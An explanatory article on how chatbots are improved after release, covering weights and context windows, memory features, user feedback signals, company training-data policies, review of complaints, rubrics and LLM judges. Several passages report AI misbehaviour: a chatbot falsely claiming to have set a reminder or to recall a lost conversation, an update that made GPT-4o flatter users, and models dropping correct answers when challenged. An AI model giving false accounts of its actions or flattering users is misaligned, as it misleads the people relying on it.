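# How language models are improved after release: user feedback, data review, retraining and external tools

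## What happens inside a language model when a user corrects it?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. After releasing a model, companies collect complaints and ratings from users, turn some of them into training material, test new versions and replace the old ones. They also connect models to search engines, calculators and stored notes, which can supply the right answer without changing the model.

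A user's correction does not by itself change the model. Suppose a user asks a chatbot when a small city museum opened, and it answers 1987. The user correctly replies that it was 1978. The chatbot apologizes and gives 1978 for the rest of the conversation. The next day, the user asks again in a new chat, and the chatbot answers 1987.

### Weights and next-word prediction

A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and code that computes with them. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* explains training with an unfinished sentence: "Instead of turning left, she turned ___." At first the model's guesses are largely random. Training adjusts the weights slightly so that plausible words such as "right" or "around" become more likely, and repeats this across millions of sentences. *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer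 from Georgetown University's CSET, calls this stage by its usual name, pre-training.

Training adjusts a model's weights, which are numbers. OpenAI writes that its models keep no copies of the training text, though the company also removes duplicates from that text to lower the risk of a model repeating it. The weights therefore contain no separate entry for the museum's date that an engineer could correct. Many weights together make the wrong year, 1987, more probable than any other. Next-word prediction favors whatever the training text contains, true or false. The error may have arisen because few web pages mention the museum, or because one of them has the digits in the wrong order.

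A model handles text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. For example, the word "Colosseum" takes four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software then picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Each run depends only on the trained weights and the text in front of the model. Because the choice of token is partly random, the same question can get different answers on different days. The model might sometimes give the right date for the museum even if nobody has corrected it.

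### Base models, checkpoints and cutoffs

Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text well but does not yet behave like an assistant. Post-training covers all the later steps that lead to the finished chatbot. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post about an update that went wrong, describes the company's procedure. Engineers first train the base model to reproduce good answers written by people or existing models, which is called supervised fine-tuning. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Both steps change the model's weights.

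Developers save a model's weights at various points during training, and each saved version is called a checkpoint. A public chatbot runs on one checkpoint, whose weights stay fixed while it answers. An update replaces that checkpoint with another. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and over the next year released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness, each with new post-training. One of them, in April 2025, made the model flatter users so much that OpenAI went back to the previous version, whose weights it still had.

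Every model also has a knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives August 2025 for Claude Opus 4.6 and January 2026 for Opus 4.7. A newer model does not always have a later cutoff. Claude Fable 5.1 came out in September 2026 with a cutoff of June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, and Anthropic lists the same cutoff for its successor, Fable 5.2. Cutoffs explain why a model may lack information about last month's election, but not the mistake about the museum, which opened decades before any of these dates.

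### The same question in two chats

While it answers, a model can use only the text in its context window. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares this to a "working memory", separate from the text the company trained the model on. The window holds the current conversation, any documents the software has added, and usually a system prompt, which is a set of developer instructions placed before the user's first message. The windows of Anthropic's leading models can hold a million tokens.

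The museum conversation then runs like this.

1. The user asks when the museum opened. The app sends the model the system prompt and the question. The weights make 1987 the likeliest year, and the chatbot answers 1987.
2. The user types that it was 1978. The app now sends the system prompt, the question, the wrong answer and the correction, all as one text.
3. The model computes its predictions from this longer text. A mechanism called attention lets each position in the text draw on earlier positions, so the tokens of "1978" affect what follows. After the words "The museum opened in", 1978 now has the highest probability.
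4. The user asks how old the museum was in 2000. The correction is still in the window, and the chatbot can answer 22.
5. The user opens a new chat and asks the first question again. The window holds the system prompt and the question. Nothing in it mentions 1978, and the same weights again favor 1987.

Researchers call the change in steps 3 and 4 in-context learning. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) uses the same notation to describe this and learning in the weights. With in-context learning, a model keeps its original weights, computes a temporary memory from new data, and answers with that memory present. With learning in the weights, training writes the data into the weights, and the changed model answers with an empty context. The new chat in step 5 starts with the original weights and without the temporary memory.

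How close is learning in context to real training? Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, give an exact answer for a simplified block of a model, in which attention produces a vector and a matrix of weights W then multiplies it. Write a for that vector when the correction is missing from the text, and a′ for the vector when it is present. With the correction in the window, the block computes Wa′. It would compute the same thing without the correction if its weights were W + ΔW, where

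ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖².

Multiplying ΔW by a gives W(a′ − a), and adding Wa gives Wa′. In this sense the user's message works like a small edit to the weights, but the stored weights never actually change. ΔW only describes the text's effect, which differs from one token to the next and falls to zero once the text is gone. The identity holds for any text, so a false date has its own ΔW just as a true one does.

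Such temporary changes can form and partly reverse within one chat. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) measured a model's internal states and found that they shifted during a conversation about chakras. Adding one exchange partly reversed the shift. In that exchange, the user announced an evaluation and asked for a review, and the model criticized its own earlier replies.

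A model can also lose a correction before the chat ends. Models recall details less accurately as the context window fills, which *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (He, 2026) calls context rot. When a conversation outgrows the window, some chat apps drop the oldest text first. Others have the model summarize the conversation and continue from the summary, as Anthropic's *Parametric memory and context* describes. If the summary leaves out the museum's corrected date, the model no longer has the correction, and the user may see no sign that it was lost.

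A user's correction doesn't change how the model responds to other users. *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks a chatbot to put more weight on lifestyle when it discusses high cholesterol. The chatbot will do so for that user, but the next user gets the old behavior.

### Why "I'll remember that" may be false

A chatbot may well respond to a correction with "Thanks, I'll remember that." The model generates this sentence token by token, like any other, and generating it does not store anything.

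O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, found promises of this kind in real conversations. They searched 11,429 chats about Python programming, recorded in 2023 and 2024 with a chatbot that had no memory, web access or other tools. In 450 of them, a user assumed the chatbot had an ability it lacked. One user asked for a reminder to call someone in two days, and the chatbot replied that it had set one for 2pm. Another said a laptop had died during an earlier conversation about physics, and the chatbot offered to continue that conversation, although it had no record of it. The chatbot sometimes acknowledged the limit, but it explicitly refused in only a minority of the 450 chats. The study shows that such false assurances happen, but it provides little evidence of how often they happen today, because only eight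 of the chats involved memory of earlier sessions and the models are now old.

Many current chatbots have a memory feature, so a chatbot's promise to remember a correction can be true if the software saves the correction in a separate step. In Anthropic's developer documentation, a request to remember something leads the model to call a memory tool, which writes to a store outside the model. The user cannot tell from the reply alone whether that happened. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, users can turn memory off, temporary chats never create memories, and the feature does not keep every detail even when it is on.

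A model that has the tool may also not use it. In *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026), coding agents (models that carry out programming tasks in many steps) had a functioning memory tool and instructions that mentioned it 32 times. Across five runs, the agents wrote to memory at most once. In another run, the memory already held four useful notes, but the agent made no memory calls in 114 turns. This was a very small experiment on programming tasks, and a consumer chatbot gets a much plainer cue when its user says "remember this".

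### When the user is wrong

Suppose a different user wrongly insists that the museum opened in 1968. The steps are the same as before, and the chatbot may apologize and adopt 1968. Unless it looks up the date, it can only compare the user's claim with the date its weights already favor, which is also wrong.

In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) measured how models respond to a challenge that contains no information. Small open models answered multiple-choice questions, and after every answer, right or wrong, the user message was "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When the models had room for a full reply, they abandoned 4% to 20% of their right answers, depending on the model and the test, and corrected 34% to 50% of their wrong ones.

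Whether the challenge helps overall depends on how good the model was to begin with. If a is the share of right answers at the start, c the share of wrong answers that the model repairs and k the share of right answers that it abandons, accuracy changes by

(1 − a)c − ak.

The model Qwen3-4B initially answered 66% of questions correctly on a broad knowledge test. It then corrected 43.2% of its errors but changed 13.6% of its right answers to wrong ones, for a net gain of 5.7 percentage points. At the same rates, a model that started above 76% would have lost accuracy, because it had more right answers to lose. High confidence only partly prevented these losses, as Qwen3-4B still changed 11.3% of the right answers to which it had assigned a probability of at least 90%.

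These results apply only partly to the museum example. Lee tested models of up to 8 billion weights, far smaller than the leading ones, and the challenge never proposed a particular answer. The gain also depended on having enough tokens to reason. When Qwen3-4B had to reply in at most 96 tokens, it repaired 12.3% of its errors and the gain disappeared. A second attempt at reasoning helps with many test questions, but nobody can work out an opening date by reasoning, and a user who names a year gives the model a specific answer to copy. A search would help more here, because it puts a page about the museum into the context window next to the user's claim.

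### How a correction can last

Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, divide the ways a correction can have a lasting effect into two groups. Software can store the correction outside the model and bring it back into the context window when it is relevant, or training can change the model's weights.

The stored correction may be a note in one user's account. OpenAI's *How does Reference saved memories work* describes how ChatGPT adds relevant information from past conversations to new ones. The correction may also be in a document that many people's chatbots retrieve, such as the museum's own website.

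A company can also put a fact in the system prompt, the text that begins every conversation. In *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, the programmer Willison (2026) found that Anthropic's older prompt stated that Donald Trump was president and had taken office in January 2025. Without that line, the model would deny this, because its training data ended too early to make it clear. Anthropic dropped the line for Opus 4.7, which has a later training cutoff, so the fact is now in the weights and no longer needs to be in the context window. Anthropic's *System prompts* notes that changes to these prompts apply in the company's own apps, but not for developers who use the model through its programming interface. And since the model must process the prompt in every chat, a company has little reason to use space there for a fact about one small museum.

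| Route | What changes | Do the weights change? | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored memory | A note that the app adds to later chats | No | The user whose account holds the note |
| Changed document | A page or file that the software retrieves | No | Everyone whose chatbot finds the document |
| Changed system prompt | The developer's instructions at the start of each chat | No | Everyone who uses that app |
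| Post-trained update | The weights, through new post-training of a base model | Yes | Everyone who uses the new version |
| New base model | The weights, through new pre-training | Yes | Everyone who uses a chatbot built on it |

Changing the model's weights, through post-training or by training a new base model, reaches the most people, but neither route is certain to fix the date. Post-training can leave 1987 in place if nothing in the new training material concerns the museum. A new base model may repeat the error if pages with the wrong year are still in its training text. The user can get a correction saved as a note without the company's help, by asking the chatbot to save it and checking that it did. For the correction to enter post-training, the company must first have a record of the conversation and permission to train on it.

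## What do companies collect from users, and what may they train on?

The user who corrected the museum's date typed the right year into the chat, but could also have pressed the thumbs-down button under the wrong answer or sent the company a written report. Ratings and reports are explicit feedback, because the user gives them on purpose. Companies also collect implicit feedback, which they infer from users' behavior. *Feedback by Design* (2026) gives clicks, skips and viewing time as examples. A company can also infer a judgment from the user's next message.

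### What each signal shows

| Signal | What the company learns | What stays unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs or emoji | The user liked or disliked something | Which part of the answer, and why |
| Written report | What the user thinks went wrong, perhaps with the right answer | Whether the user is correct |
| Choice between two answers | Which of the two this user preferred | Whether either answer is true |
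| Regenerated answer | The user wanted another attempt | Whether the first one was wrong, dull or only one of several ideas the user wanted |
| Kept or deleted edit | Whether the model's text or code stayed in the document | Whether the user checked it before keeping it |
| Next message | Often the complaint itself, in the user's own words | Whether a repeated question, a thank-you or silence was a judgment at all |

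A thumbs-down under the museum answer could be about the date, the length or the tone. A written report can include the correct year, 1978, which makes it the most useful signal for fixing this error, but it also takes the most effort. A choice between two answers doesn't help if both give 1987. In *UXBench*, a study of a large Chinese AI assistant, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out that such choices also differ from normal use, where people usually see one answer at a time. They add that actions can be ambiguous too, since someone who shares an answer may like it or may want to complain about it.

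The user's next message gives more information but is harder to interpret. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) describes an experiment in which a small model learns from its users. A language model first checks whether each reaction is a clear verdict on the result. Sarcasm, hedging, silence and thanks for the effort all count as unclear. Only a clear verdict gets a score, from 0 for a wrong result to 100 for one that is exactly right.

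### How often people rate answers

Users rarely press feedback buttons. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of Cider Chat, an assistant for software developers, for nine weeks. They rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, and those ratings came from 2% of the conversations. Emoji reactions are also rare. At Meta, users give a heart to about 0.1% of messages.

Hong and colleagues compared dislikes with other signs of dissatisfaction in 40,000 conversations. Users pressed the dislike button 65 times, or in 0.16% of conversations. They repeated a question 10,337 times and rephrased one 4,773 times. The researchers also counted 199 complaints, 187 dismissive replies and 756 cases of skimming, in which the user sent the next message too soon to have read the answer properly. Implicit feedback was also much more common than ratings in other research. In *User Feedback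 in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), annotators found feedback in 43 of 74 users' second messages.

Counting repeated and rephrased questions overstates dissatisfaction, because people also repeat a question to get a different version of a good answer. Hong and colleagues designed their rules for skimming and follow-up complaints by studying what happened around explicit dislikes, so the rules may work best for people who behave like the few who press the dislike button.

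If users disliked the wrong museum date at the average rate of 0.16%, it would draw about 16 dislikes in 10,000 conversations. The real number could be higher, because wrong answers annoy people more than right ones, or lower, because most people who ask when a museum opened don't know the answer and have no reason to object.

A small difference in how often users rate answers can also give one group most of the influence. Suppose half of an app's users rate 2% of the answers they get and the other half rate 0.5%. If both halves ask the same number of questions, the first half supplies 80% of the ratings.

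### Faults in the feedback tools

People may also give little feedback because the tools for giving it are poor. Frik, Bernd and colleagues studied this with the online marketplace eBay in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026). They inspected 40 popular products with AI features and found that 8 had no way to give feedback on those features. They then chose 12 of the products and asked 24 eBay employees, including designers, engineers and lawyers, to judge three each on 11 criteria, such as whether the feedback button was easy to find.

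Some feedback buttons appeared only when the user hovered over an answer or held a finger on it. Some products took feedback on their websites but not in their mobile apps. Nearly all asked what was wrong with an answer, but far fewer asked what was good about it. Users could select ready-made reasons such as "Being lazy" and "overactive refusal". The employees found it hard to tell "irrelevant" from "inaccurate"; a wrong date, for example, could fall under either. Most products did not explain who would see the feedback or what other data would go with it.

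The team then designed a prototype for four eBay features. Thumbs icons opened a form with eight ready-made reasons and a text box, all optional. After sending the form, the user saw a thank-you message with a link to withdraw the feedback.

Thirteen American eBay users, aged 36 to 70, tried it in one-hour video interviews. Each watched a clip of an AI feature, imagined a problem with the feature, such as a biased or inaccurate answer, and reported it while thinking aloud. The researchers adjusted some of the wording and design between interviews.

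Every participant noticed the thumbs buttons when they were below the AI's output, but some missed them when they were on top of an image. Most either doubted that they could select several reasons or assumed they couldn't, and many overlooked the link for withdrawing feedback. Some participants saw the thumbs as a simple vote, so when they had a serious or technical problem, they looked for a "report" option or customer support instead. Thumbs data may therefore miss some of the most important problems.

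Frik and colleagues recommend keeping the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and adding a separate "Report a problem" option. The form should list six to eight reasons, including "Other", with the instruction to choose all that apply. Written details should remain optional, because users who feel obliged to write something may leave without voting.

The interviews show where people get confused, but not whether the new form would bring in more or better feedback, because the participants were reporting imaginary problems to researchers who had paid them $50. eBay also had a stake in the study. It funded two of the four authors, employed the other two and edited the manuscript to keep confidential information out. The two outside authors ran the user tests.

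### The rules at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

A company can train on a user's report, however clear, only if its rules allow it. The table compares the rules for three chatbots in late 2026, based on OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. Anthropic's storage periods come from its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025).

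| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal accounts | Training is on by default for Free, Plus and Pro | Training if the user's setting allows it | Training while the "Keep activity" setting is on |
| Storage of ordinary chats | In the history unless the user deletes them | Five years if the user allows training, otherwise 30 days | 18 months by default; up to three years for chats that people have reviewed |
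| Temporary or incognito chats | No training; storage for up to 30 days | No use for improving Claude | No training; storage for 72 hours |
| Business accounts | No training by default | No training by default | Different terms may apply to work and school accounts |

ChatGPT users who have switched off training can still give an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* warns that the company may then train on the entire conversation, which users can easily miss. If a user asked about a medical problem and later, in the same chat, gave a thumbs-down for a date in an answer about a museum, OpenAI could train on the medical question too.

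When a user rates an answer, Anthropic also stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it. It first removes the link to the user's identity, and it does not combine the feedback with the user's other chats. Google collects more context. If a user with "Keep activity" off sends feedback, Google takes the last 24 hours of that person's chats, including uploaded files and data from connected apps. Trained staff review this material, and Google keeps it for up to three years.

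Few users are likely to expect all of this. Many participants in the eBay study assumed that a thumbs-down would also send the AI's answer and the conversation that led to it. Only two of the 13 mentioned data they had not entered themselves, such as their location or purchase history. Some of the products that Frik and colleagues examined sent the vote to the company before showing the privacy notice.

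Defaults matter because many people never change them. Until 2025, Anthropic trained on consumers' chats only if they had opted in. It can now train on the chats unless users opt out, as Wheeler (2025) recorded in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks companies' terms. Anthropic presented the change as a choice, which new users could make when signing up and existing users had to make by October 8, 2025 to keep using Claude.

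Opting out also has exceptions unrelated to ratings. Anthropic may use conversations flagged for a safety review to train the models that detect misuse. OpenAI may train on sessions in Daybreak, one of its special-access programs for sensitive work, even if the user has switched training off. OpenAI says this helps it guard against misuse in cybersecurity.

Business customers have more protection, but rated conversations can be an exception here too. Anthropic says in its business policy that it may train on conversations that employees rate, and it stores them for up to five years. The owner of a company's Team or Enterprise plan can turn off the rating buttons. For developers who use OpenAI's models through its API, feedback sharing is off by default. If the account owner turns it on, OpenAI adds a thumbs-down button to its testing page, and a developer who presses it can choose to send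 the conversation up to that point, including any files.

Google describes its human reviewers in the most detail. They read a subset of the chats, judge whether answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, so deleting a chat doesn't delete a copy they have already seen. Turning off "Keep activity" stops reviews meant to improve the product, but people may still read chats for safety reasons.

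### The rules at Meta

Meta lists people's interactions with its AI features among its training data and adds new data continuously. Facebook's privacy policy has covered these features since December 2025, according to *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025). The company collects prompts, answers and feedback.

Opting out is less straightforward at Meta than at the other three companies. Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (November 2024) reported that only users in Brazil and Europe could opt out. Users elsewhere could delete their chats with Meta AI to keep those chats out of future training. In an email to a user who had objected, Meta (2025) promised to leave that person's AI chats and public posts out of future model development. Martisiute's *How to Opt Out of Meta AI Training* (September 2026), a guide for the data-removal company DeleteMe,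 explains how to file an objection in the Facebook app. Meta then reviews the request and replies.

Both people and software review interactions with Meta's AI, according to Meta's *Privacy Matters* (2023). According to the privacy notice for Meta's Quest headsets, trained reviewers may process voice recordings if the user has allowed Meta to store them for product improvement. *How to stop Meta training its AI models on your smart glasses' visual data* (Bell, 2026) describes a setting that affects whether workers can review photos and videos from the glasses. Meta sets no fixed storage period for some data from its AI app and decides case by case how long it needs the data.

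### Whose corrections are missing

These rules leave out some of the people best placed to spot mistakes. Suppose the museum's curator sees the wrong date while using a chatbot through the museum's business account. The curator knows the right year, but the chatbot company will not train on the correction by default. It does train by default on chats from a tourist with a free account, who may never notice the error. Accountants, engineers and other specialists who mainly use chatbots at work are left out in the same way as the curator. Even a company that trains on rated business chats misses any correction in a chat that nobody rated.

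Temporary chats may remove whole subjects from the data companies collect. People probably use them more for health, money and relationships than for recipes, so corrections on private matters are less likely to reach the company. Research has a similar problem. For example, Hong and colleagues used only conversations from users who had joined a voluntary data-sharing program.

Collecting more chats doesn't solve this if the same groups are still missing. A million conversations from free accounts would include none from the curator's business account. Frik and colleagues suggest recording background information about the people who give feedback, so that a company can correct for over- or underrepresented groups. That would help only with groups that give at least some feedback, and it would require collecting more personal data.

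### What an opt-out cannot undo

An opt-out applies to the future. OpenAI's covers only new conversations, so the company may still train on older ones (*What if I want to keep my history on*). Anthropic's promise about deleted chats and Meta's reply to the user who objected also concern only future training.

None of these settings changes a finished model. As with the museum's date, the weights contain no separate entry that the company could delete to remove an old conversation. The surest way to remove the conversation's influence is to train a new version without it, and companies don't promise to do that when a user opts out. A user who opts out today may therefore keep talking to a model trained on their old chats.

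## How does a complaint become training data?

The user who corrected the museum's date allows the company to train on their chats, so it may use this conversation. Before the correction can affect the model's weights, people or software must find it among millions of chats, check it and rewrite it in a form that training software can use.

OpenAI and Google describe how they separate chats from user accounts and have people review answers. OpenAI has also published explanations of how it traced complaints to their causes, and Anthropic advises developers to turn reported failures into tests. None of these documents describes the full path of a single factual complaint. The order of the steps below is therefore inferred, as is the idea that companies group complaints about one fact or check whether a correction applies to everyone.

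### From a chat to a confirmed error

Written reports are the easiest complaints to find. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how OpenAI handled a wave of complaints about Codex, its coding agent. The team added choices such as "bug" and "bad result" to the feedback command and linked each report to the hardware that produced the answer. It was soon sorting more than 100 reports a day.

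A company can find complaints that users type into the chat by having a language model read conversations and label the messages that contain feedback. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* tested GPT-4o-mini on conversations in which researchers had labeled every user message after the first. The model found 36% of the feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Newer models may do better. Praise also needs checking, because some users praised the chatbot for going along with a harmful request.

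**Removing personal data.** Before training on chats, OpenAI separates them from users' accounts and filters out identifying information (OpenAI, 2025). It also uses a version of its Privacy Filter, a small model that masks names, addresses, account numbers, private dates and other personal details. In a standard test, the public version found 98% of the personal details, and 94% of what it masked was personal. The filter is meant to leave public facts alone, but OpenAI warns that it can mask too much or too little in short texts. For example, if it mistook the year in the reply "No, 1978" for someone's date of birth, the company could still see that the user had complained but would lose the correction.

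Users may report the same error in different words. Grouping these reports shows how common the error is and saves reviewers from checking it repeatedly. The Codex team looked for trends across reports, such as complaints about slow answers. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends giving priority to the failures that affect users most. By that standard, a wrong opening date for a small museum would be a low priority. Ten reports don't make a correction ten times as reliable, since all ten users may have read the same web page.

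**Finding the cause.** A bad answer can come from the hardware or surrounding software as well as from the model's weights. The Codex team found that some older hardware gave slightly worse results, and removed it. Accuracy also fell when the software summarized a long conversation several times. In fewer than 0.25% of sessions, a bug in the code that picks tokens made the model switch languages mid-sentence. Other problems came from the model's own behavior, such as deleting and recreating a file after a failed edit. Anthropic has also had technical faults that looked like model errors.

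A reviewer could ask the museum question in several new chats with search turned off. If the chatbot usually answers 1987, the error is in the model's weights. If the wrong year appears only with search on, the chatbot has probably found a page with the wrong date, and more training may not help.

Sometimes a complaint leads a company to find a fault in the training itself and remove training material instead of adding it. After the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was too familiar with them. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company then searched for verbal habits and found that ChatGPT was using the word "goblin" 175% more often than before. It later traced the habit to a score used to train an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin". OpenAI stopped using the score and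 filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training by then.

**Checking the facts.** The reviewer needs evidence that comes from neither the user nor the model, such as the museum's own records or a newspaper report of the opening. Google has reviewers judge whether answers are accurate, but its privacy pages do not explain how the reviewers check facts. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) let annotators use a language model to find sources for unfamiliar facts, but not to decide whether a claim was true. If annotators still could not verify a claim, they marked it "unfamiliar".

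The research may show that the question itself is unclear, for instance if the museum opened in 1978 and moved to its present building in 1987. Anthropic says that two experts working separately should reach the same verdict on a good test question. If they can't, the reviewer should reword it, perhaps by asking when the museum first opened to the public.

Developers also have to decide whether a complaint's lesson applies to everyone. A correction to a museum's opening date does, but many complaints are about personal preferences. In an example from Don-Yehiya and colleagues, someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. Training on that complaint could lead the model to give vegan recipes to people who never asked for them. Li and colleagues point out that one message may also contain several lessons that apply in different circumstances.

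Don-Yehiya and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash to separate general corrections from personal ones. The model classified each complaint by whether it would improve the answer for anyone asking the same question, and labeled 47.9% of the feedback relevant to all users. A human annotator checked 165 of these labels and found 86.1% right and 7.3% wrong. The annotator lacked the knowledge to judge the rest.

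### Four ways to write the correction

Once a reviewer has confirmed the date, the company can write the correction in four forms.

| Item | What it contains | What the company does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Example answer | "When did the museum open?" and the answer "The museum opened in 1978." | Trains the model to reproduce the answer |
| Preferred and rejected pair | The question with two answers, one giving 1978 (preferred) and one giving 1987 (rejected) | Trains the model to favor the preferred answer, directly or through a reward model that predicts people's ratings |
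| Question with a checkable answer | The question and the correct year, 1978 | Lets the model write its own answers and rewards the correct ones |
| Test for later versions | The question in several wordings and the correct year, kept out of training | Checks whether each new version gets the date right |

Google's reviewers suggest better answers, which Google uses to improve its models. Software can also draft such answers. *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (2026) uses prompts that tell a language model to turn a user's replies into clear instructions, ignore remarks unrelated to the original question, and then revise the first answer. In the museum example, the instruction could be "Give 1978 as the opening year."

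Pairs of preferred and rejected answers are standard training material, as are questions with checkable answers, but it is an inference that companies make either from individual users' factual corrections. If a user corrects a date, the two answers in the pair should differ only in that date. If the preferred answer is also longer or friendlier, the model may learn to write longer or friendlier answers instead of learning the correct date.

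A poorly designed program can misjudge even a checkable answer. One that looks for "1978" anywhere in the text would accept the wrong answer "It opened in 1987, not 1978." One that requires the exact sentence "The museum opened in 1978" would reject a correct answer worded differently. Anthropic notes that simple code checks are fast and cheap but can reject valid answers written in an unexpected form.

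The best documented use of complaints is to turn them into tests. Anthropic suggests that developers of AI agents start with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures and give each one a reference solution, which shows that the task is possible and the grader works. The model should attempt each task several times, because its output varies. If it succeeds at a task 75% of the time, its chance of succeeding three times in a row is 0.75³, or about 42%.

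Anthropic also recommends testing both cases where a behavior should occur and cases where it should not. A company that tests only whether the model accepts correct dates from users could end up with a model that accepts any date, so the tests should also include a conversation in which the user wrongly insists on 1968.

### Human raters and written rubrics

OpenAI gets feedback from paid AI trainers, employees, users who allow training on their data, and red teamers, who try to make the model misbehave. A careful generalist with a good source can check the museum's date, but complaints about medicine, law or finance often need a specialist.

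OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how more than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI update a model. They wrote ideal answers, rated the safety of responses and advised on the company's approach. The psychiatrists and psychologists among them reviewed more than 1,800 responses involving serious mental health situations. These specialists agreed only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable.

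A rubric, or written list of criteria, makes judgments more consistent. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 finance and law professionals wrote 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria for grading the answers. Each criterion had to cover one point, be clearly true or false, and contain everything the grader needed. The professionals gave each criterion a weight from −10 to 10, with negative weights for faults. A second expert reviewed each task and gave feedback to its author.

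In the same style, a rubric for the museum question might give 10 points for stating that the museum opened in 1978, 2 points for naming a reliable source, and −8 points for giving a different opening year. A fluent answer with the wrong date would score badly.

Akyürek and colleagues asked independent experts whether the finished criteria were clear and valid, and the experts agreed with 93.9% of the criteria. Experts agreed less when they had to decide whether an answer met a criterion.

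Raw agreement can look better than it is, because raters sometimes agree by chance. Suppose two raters each approve 80% of answers at random. They will both approve 64% and both reject 4%, so they agree on 68% without reading anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the share expected by chance. If the two raters agree on 84% of the answers, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5. Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

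Some qualities are also harder to judge than others. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from chatbots, two experts agreed well on how much an answer soothed the user but much less on how much it endorsed what the user had said. Raters without clinical training could not replace the experts in judging soothing, because their average rating agreed less with the experts' average (kappa 0.53) than the two experts agreed with each other (kappa 0.80).

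### Can a language model do the grading?

Expert review is expensive. In *LexRubric* (2026), three legal experts cost about $221 to score 50 items, or about $1.50 per expert per item. At that rate, the same review of 100,000 items would cost about $450,000. Companies and researchers therefore often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades or compares answers.

LLM judges sometimes agree with experts about as much as experts agree with each other, but results vary widely. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared three judges with experts on 100 samples of AI-written research plans. The judges did better on objective criteria, such as whether a plan met the stated requirements, than on subjective ones, such as whether it was clear how to carry out the plan.

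| Raters compared | What they judged | Kappa | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two experts | Legal and financial answers | 0.59 | Akyürek and colleagues |
| LLM judges and experts | Legal and financial answers | 0.54 to 0.61 | Akyürek and colleagues |
| Two experts | Emotional support | 0.40 to 0.80 | *What Users Cannot See* |
| LLM judges and the experts' average | Emotional support | 0.63 to 0.72 | *What Users Cannot See* |
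| LLM judge and experts | Legal answers | 0.59 | *LexRubric* |
| Majority of three LLM judges and experts | Research plans | 0.30 | *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* |
| The weakest of those three judges and experts | Research plans | 0.08 | *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* |

The studies used different tasks and scales, so small differences between rows mean little. Comparing the judges with an average of two experts also raises their scores for emotional support, because averaging smooths out each expert's quirks.

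A judge can grade an answer incorrectly even when it has the correct one. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) studies judges that receive a question, a reference answer and a new answer to grade. They should rely on the reference, but what they learned in training can interfere. For example, a judge that learned 1987 in training might mark 1978 wrong even though the reference gives 1978.

For medical answers, *CQA-Eval* (2025) recommends using LLM judges to supplement experts when they are scarce, but not to replace them. More detailed instructions did not consistently improve its judge's agreement with the experts. The model could sensibly search for sources and grade the easy cases, while people check a sample of its grades and decide the disputed ones.

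### Do complaints help a model fix its answers?

This work is worthwhile only if complaints help a model fix errors it would otherwise miss. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested this with 1,000 complaints from real conversations that had passed the filter for relevance to other users. Two models, the large Gemini 3 Flash and the small Qwen3-8B, revised each criticized answer once with the complaint and once without it. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then checked whether each revision resolved the complaint.

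The large model resolved 70% of the issues without the complaint and 89% with it. The small model improved from 26% to 53%. The complaints helped both models, although the large model could find most of the problems by itself.

The researchers also planted errors in 500 good answers, making four flawed versions of each, so they knew exactly what was wrong in all 2,000. They swapped a name or number for a plausible wrong one, reversed cause and effect, left out a vital detail or reversed a logical condition. The large model fixed 86.3% of the planted errors without feedback and 95.6% when the feedback explained how to fix them. Depending on the model, explaining the fix raised the success rate by about 9 to 32 percentage points, while saying only that something was wrong raised it by about 3 to 10.

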